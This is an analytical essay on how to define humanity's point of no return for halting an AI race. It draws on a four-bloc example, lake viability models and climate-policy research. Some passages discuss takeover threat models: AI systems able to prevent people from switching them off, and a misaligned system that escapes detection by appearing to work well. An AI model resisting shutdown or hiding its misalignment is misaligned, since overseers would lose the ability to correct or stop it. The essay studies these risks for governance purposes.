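The leaders of the powers in an AI race can hold back today. Later they may be unable to, or it may no longer help, and people who speak of humanity's point of no return could mean at least five different dates. In the four-bloc example, suppose that no AI gets out of control until year 10, that a halt in force by the end of year 3 keeps anyone else from starting, and that the blocs let every chance go by. The five dates are then as follows:

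| Name | Humanity passes its point of no return when | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First miss | people first fail to agree on a halt they could have had | Year 1 |
| Last working date | no joint action would bring about a halt any more | End of year 3 |
| Last starting date | anyone who began to organise a halt would finish too late | End of year 2 |
| Probability date | the chance of success, given everyone's best efforts, falls below a stated level | Depends on the level |
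| Organising date | people can no longer form a body that could bring about a halt in time | Depends on how long that takes |

The last working date is the end of year 3 because the four blocs could still close all their laboratories on the last day of that year. But a verified treaty takes a year to set up, so unless they begin one by the end of year 2, they can stop in time only by trusting each other.

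### Whether the first miss settles everything

The first miss need not be the point of no return, because the blocs can try again, although a halt is easiest in year 1, when only A and B have to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they can make one independent attempt a year, and that with everyone's best efforts it succeeds with probability 0.5 in year 1, 0.3 in year 2 and 0.05 in year 3, when it is too late for a treaty. At the start, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67.

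| Attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Overall chance of a halt before it | Overall chance if it fails | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Year 2 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Year 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The overall chance falls in the same way if the blocs don't try at all. After the first miss, the chance of a halt is still about one in three, so humanity has not passed its point of no return. But that miss causes the largest drop in the chance, while the miss that finally makes a halt impossible lowers it by only 0.05.

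If an attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, and *V* is the chance that a later one succeeds, missing it lowers the overall chance by *p*(1 − *V*). The loss is therefore large when the attempt was likely to succeed and later ones are not, which need not be true of the first attempt. If three successive attempts had chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05, perhaps because the blocs took the danger seriously only in year 2, missing the first would lower the overall chance by about 0.04 and missing the second by 0.57. People deciding when to make their greatest effort should look for the attempt whose loss would lower the overall chance most, which may come well before the point of no return.

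The first miss is the point of no return only if it closes every later route. That would happen if A used year 1 to build an AI that nobody could ever control, or if the talks failed so badly that the blocs never negotiated again. The overall chance would then be 0.5 at the start and zero after the miss.

Sometimes a failure only reveals that a route was already closed. If A's government will break any treaty it signs, the attempt in year 1 will fail and so will the later ones, but the first failure won't have caused the others.

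The first miss is also hard to identify. A critic commenting on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that anyone pessimistic about aligning AI should think most of the chances are already gone. He suggests that some were lost when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. If the first miss were the point of no return, humanity might have passed it before anyone had built a computer, and knowing the date wouldn't help us judge whether a halt is possible now.

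### A lake that still looks clear

Viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within chosen limits, can define the last working date more exactly. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the *viability kernel* as the set of starting states from which the system can stay within the limits forever. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* also defines a *viable-capture basin*, the set of states from which the system can reach a target before it leaves the limits. If the target is a halt and the limits exclude a catastrophe, humanity passes its last working date when it leaves this basin.

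People have to maintain a halt as well as reach it. *From lakes and glades* calls a region where the system stays safe without any effort a "shelter". A halt that depends on inspectors would not be a shelter.

Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, apply the theory to a lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. Too much phosphorus makes the lake eutrophic, which harms wildlife and annoys residents and tourists. A committee of farmers and local officials wants to keep the concentration *P* at or below 1.4 micrograms per litre, while allowing an inflow *L* of at least 0.1 so that farming can continue. With the values used for one version of the lake, the concentration changes at the rate

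*L* − 0.7*P* + *P*<sup>8</sup>/(1 + *P*<sup>8</sup>).

The middle term is the phosphorus that settles or flows out, and the last is what the lake recycles. Suppose the farmers have already cut the inflow to its minimum:

| Concentration | Lost from the lake | Recycled | Rate of change with the least inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 | +0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | +0.07 |
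| 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | +0.06 |

The lake recovers from a concentration of 1.0, but above about 1.09 it gets worse whatever the farmers do, until it crosses the limit of 1.4. A lake at 1.2 is therefore within the limit but already lost. If the farmers are still using a lot of fertiliser, the lake is lost at an even lower concentration, because they can reduce the inflow only gradually. The last starting date comes before the last working date for the same reason.

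What counts as "lost" depends on what the committee is willing to do. Alvarez and colleagues mention three ways out for a lake outside the kernel: accept looser limits, allow stronger measures, or change the lake itself. Similarly, the blocs might reopen a route in year 4 if they invented a way to detect the outside builders. The last working date is therefore final only for the measures considered in calculating it.

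### Risk and delay in climate science

Climate scientists have used these ideas to calculate dates. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) starts with a safe range of temperatures, a set of possible emission cuts and a required probability of being safe. One version of its point of no return is the first year in which even the most drastic cuts in the set would leave the climate outside the safe range in 2100. Another version allows the climate to leave the safe range, but only for a stated number of years.

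Van Zalinge and colleagues also separate the decision to act from its effect. Governments and industries need time to start cutting emissions, and greenhouse gas concentrations keep rising for a while after the cuts begin. The paper sets the point of no return at the date when concentrations would have to start falling. If that date were 2060 and the two delays added up to 20 years, governments would have to decide by 2040.

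Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, calculated when governments would have to start a transition to renewable energy to keep warming below 2°C in 2100. The answer varied by decades:

| Accepted risk of exceeding 2°C | How fast countries act | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Renewable share rises by 2 percentage points a year | 2022 |
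| One third | Renewable share rises by 2 points a year | 2035 |
| One third | The same, with large-scale removal of carbon dioxide late in the century | 2042 |
| One third | Renewable share rises by 5 points a year | 2045 |
| One third | All emissions stop at once | 2050s |

People who disagree about the point of no return may therefore agree about the climate and differ only over how much risk to accept or how fast countries can change. The chance of staying below 2°C also falls gradually as the start is delayed. For the slowest of these transitions, it is 67 per cent with a start in 2035 and 47 per cent with a start in 2040.

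The probability date applies the same method to a halt. In the four-bloc example, the overall chance of a halt drops below 0.5 when the blocs miss their first attempt, and below 0.1 when they miss the second. With a level of 0.01, the date is the end of year 3. With a level of 0.7, humanity was past its point of no return before the example began.

The probability date can therefore match the first miss, the last starting date or the last working date, depending on the level chosen. A warning that uses it means little unless it states the level. Passing the date also does not show that people should give up, since a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe may be well worth taking.

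### Why the members' dates are not enough

One might hope to find humanity's point of no return by asking each government for its own. This fails in the four-bloc example, because no single bloc can halt AI in any year, while several blocs together can:

| Who acts | Last working date |
|---|---|
| Any one bloc | None, since it never had the ability |
| A and B | End of year 1 |
| A, B and C | End of year 2 |
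| All four blocs | End of year 3 |
| Everyone, including the outside builders | Not until AI systems can prevent people from switching them off |

We need to consider larger coalitions because looking only at single blocs would lead us to conclude that humanity was never able to halt AI. Humanity can do whatever any group within it can do, as long as the other members can stay out of the way. So the last date on which humanity could halt AI can't be earlier than that of any coalition in the table.

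The last row, however, uses Collins's broad sense of ability, in which everyone together can still halt AI in year 4 and for years afterwards. Its date may be real, but a government planning a treaty can't use it. The end of year 3 is more useful because it depends only on what four governments could do without relying on the outside builders.

Members may also disagree about how the danger works. Alvarez and colleagues give each member of the lake committee a different model of the lake, and show that it is hard to combine the plans each member considers safe into a plan for the group. They look instead for states from which the group can keep the lake within its limits even though the models conflict.

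Governments could face the same difficulty. Suppose government A thinks a cap on computing power would be enough, government B thinks only a ban on research would work, and each policy takes a year to set up. Each government thinks it can wait until the end of year 2 to start. A plan that both would trust needs both policies, and if the same officials have to set up one after the other, they must start by the end of year 1. The point of no return for that plan is then a year earlier than the one each government recognizes.

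### Forming a body that can act

The organising date applies where nobody can yet make the decision that matters. The last starting date for a treaty assumes that the blocs can already negotiate one. If they first needed a year to set up a council, they would have to begin by the end of year 1. A campaigner who waited until year 2 would have missed the organising date, even though there would still seem to be a year for negotiations and the blocs could still close their laboratories at any time.

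If the council already exists, the organising date is the same as the last starting date. The organising date is most useful for an unorganised group, where people must create one ability before they can create the next. It also avoids the objection that humanity has no point of no return because humanity can't act. Officials in A and B can act, so we can ask when they lose the chance to help form something that could bring about a halt.

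But people must form the body early enough for it to work. A world agency founded in year 6 might have an excellent constitution but no way to find the outside builders. If someone invented a new way to find them, the agency could still bring about a halt, and the end of year 3 would not have been humanity's last working date. The organising date therefore depends on what people might later invent, which makes it hard to calculate.

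### A falling ball and a net of unknown strength

Kokotajlo's critic makes the more general objection that Kokotajlo treats the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it depends on what somebody is able to do. He asks us to imagine a falling ball and say when it becomes too late to stop it. We can't answer until we know how we might stop the ball. If we have a net that can catch the ball only below a certain speed, the point of no return is the moment the ball reaches that speed. A net that can catch it at up to 19.6 metres per second gives us two seconds, and one that can catch it at up to 49 gives us five.

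The critic adds that we can't use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. Similarly, we can't assume humanity has until 2030 and use that date to work out how good the inspectors need to be, because better inspectors might give humanity until 2032.

Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He answers that he defined the date relative to a "we" with some present influence, and it comes when most of that influence has gone, even if the group had far more five years ago. The critic still expects real influence to be too complicated for anyone to find a single moment when everything went wrong. Another commenter points out that if anything people could physically do counts as an option, there is hardly any point of no return, because somebody "could" always type the code for a safe superintelligence.

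A date for the point of no return is meaningless without its assumptions, but this objection doesn't make the notion useless, because the assumptions can be stated. The climate scientists state which emissions cuts they consider possible and what risk they accept. People choose which question to ask, but its answer doesn't depend on their plans. In the four-bloc example, "the four blocs can no longer set up a verified treaty before outside builders appear" is either true or false at any given time.

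The critic's complaint about complexity applies mainly to gradual losses, as in the table of chances. For those losses, it seems better to report how the chance is falling than to pick one date. But some losses are abrupt. For example, if a government publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them.

### Hard and soft points of no return

Some people think humanity can pass a point of no return while it is still physically able to stop AI. *AI timelines and points of no return*, by Gabriel Alfour, distinguishes two points. The *hard* one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The *soft* one comes when people will not want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic relationships. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first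 and is about as hard to recover from as the hard one.

One commenter thinks humanity has clearly passed the soft point already. Another gives a small example of attachment to AI. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers because the public liked it. This shows that users can make a company reverse a decision, but it concerns only one model, and a company that gives in once may refuse later.

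Another objection is that a lack of geopolitical will, which Alfour had also used to define the soft point, may not be a point of no return, because the will might come back. The commenter who raised it imagines Xi Jinping ordering a secret study and deciding that superintelligence must be stopped, or voters electing opponents of AI after it has ruined the labour market. He also suggests coups, which he admits are unpleasant, but he doubts that any of these events would reliably prevent a small group from building superintelligence.

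Even forecasts of political will are unstable. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt *AI 2040: Plan A*, his and his colleagues' proposal for delaying superintelligence.

Alfour replies that the soft point comes only when there is no going back, because everything is so "captive" that no independent will to govern is left. It isn't enough that nobody happens to want regulation. This definition is close to the organising date, because a captive society could no longer produce a government able to decide against AI. The reply answers the objection, but it also makes the soft point much harder to reach. A parliament might have passed it if it can no longer form a view except through systems whose owners want to keep them running, but not if it merely votes against a halt because its voters enjoy AI.

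Another answer allows will to fluctuate. A lapse in will causes a point of no return if it lasts until it is too late to act, even if will later returns. Suppose the blocs are unwilling to stop at the start of year 1, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that they become willing. The chance that they become willing within ten years is 89 per cent, but the chance that they do so by the end of year 3 is only 49 per cent, and by the end of year 2, in time to begin a treaty, 36 per cent. So the most likely outcome is that the blocs eventually want a treaty, but too late for it to avert the danger.

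*Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a climate model, in which a committed minority tries to overturn a social convention of doing nothing. The minority succeeds in about 40 per cent of the simulations, but usually quite late, and the later it succeeds, the hotter the world is in 2100. The model shows how people can recover the will to act after they have lost much of what they could have achieved with it, though it can't be used to predict how fast opinion about AI will change.

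Fluctuating will does create a problem for the probability date. The 0.05 chance left at the start of year 3 might combine a 0.1 chance that an accident frightens the blocs with a 0.5 chance that they then stop. If the accident happens, the chance jumps from 0.05 to 0.5. Someone who had set the threshold for the point of no return at 0.1 would have to say that humanity had passed it and then come back. It would be better to say that a return had become unlikely, and to keep "no return" for cases where no such jump is possible.

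### Whether anyone would notice

People might recognise some of these dates when they pass. For example, if the last working date depends on how many powers can build dangerous AI, intelligence agencies may see that number rise. The last starting date is much easier to miss. On the first day of year 3, the same laboratories are open as the day before, and the same governments could close them. The only change is that there is no longer enough time left to finish a year's work. Similarly, the lake at 1.2 micrograms looks harmless to anyone who checks only whether it is below 1.4.

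Even with good measurements, scientists may be late to notice that a threshold has been crossed. Aengenheyster and colleagues found their dates by running thousands of simulated futures and counting how many stayed below the threshold, but in reality there is only one future to observe. They expect people to recognise the crossing of a real threshold only in hindsight, from long averages, and conclude that governments should be more cautious.

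With AI, people also disagree about what they are looking for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions of *loss of control*, which occurs when people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as leaving no clear path to regaining control, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that it is irreversible. An official using the code's definition could report a loss of control that engineers contained a week later, and someone using the *Safety Report*'s definition might think the point of no return had passed. Stix and colleagues warn that such confusion makes early warnings harder to identify and can lead to false alarms.

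They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People could live in this state for years, and Stix and colleagues think monitoring and emergency plans could prevent a loss of control during that time. The state is not itself a point of no return, but it could lead to one with little warning.

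One commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* places the point at the moment when even the people in charge lose the ability to detect a misaligned AI system or do anything about it. If they can't detect one, they also won't notice that they have passed this point, because the system will seem to be working well.

People may start too late if they overestimate how much time they have, or give up while a halt is still possible if they wrongly think the point has passed. *Points of No Return* (2009) argues that climatic points of no return make the value of acting radically uncertain, and that the usual precautionary rules can't deal with this. In simple cases, one can still estimate the value of an attempt. If the blocs are 80 per cent sure that it is too late, but would otherwise have an even chance of success, their overall chance is 10 per cent. They should probably try, unless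 the attempt would do great harm.

An attempt would also provide evidence about whether the blocs had already passed the point of no return. They had not passed it when they began if they bring about a halt that works, but if they fail, they may have either been too late or tried the wrong plan.
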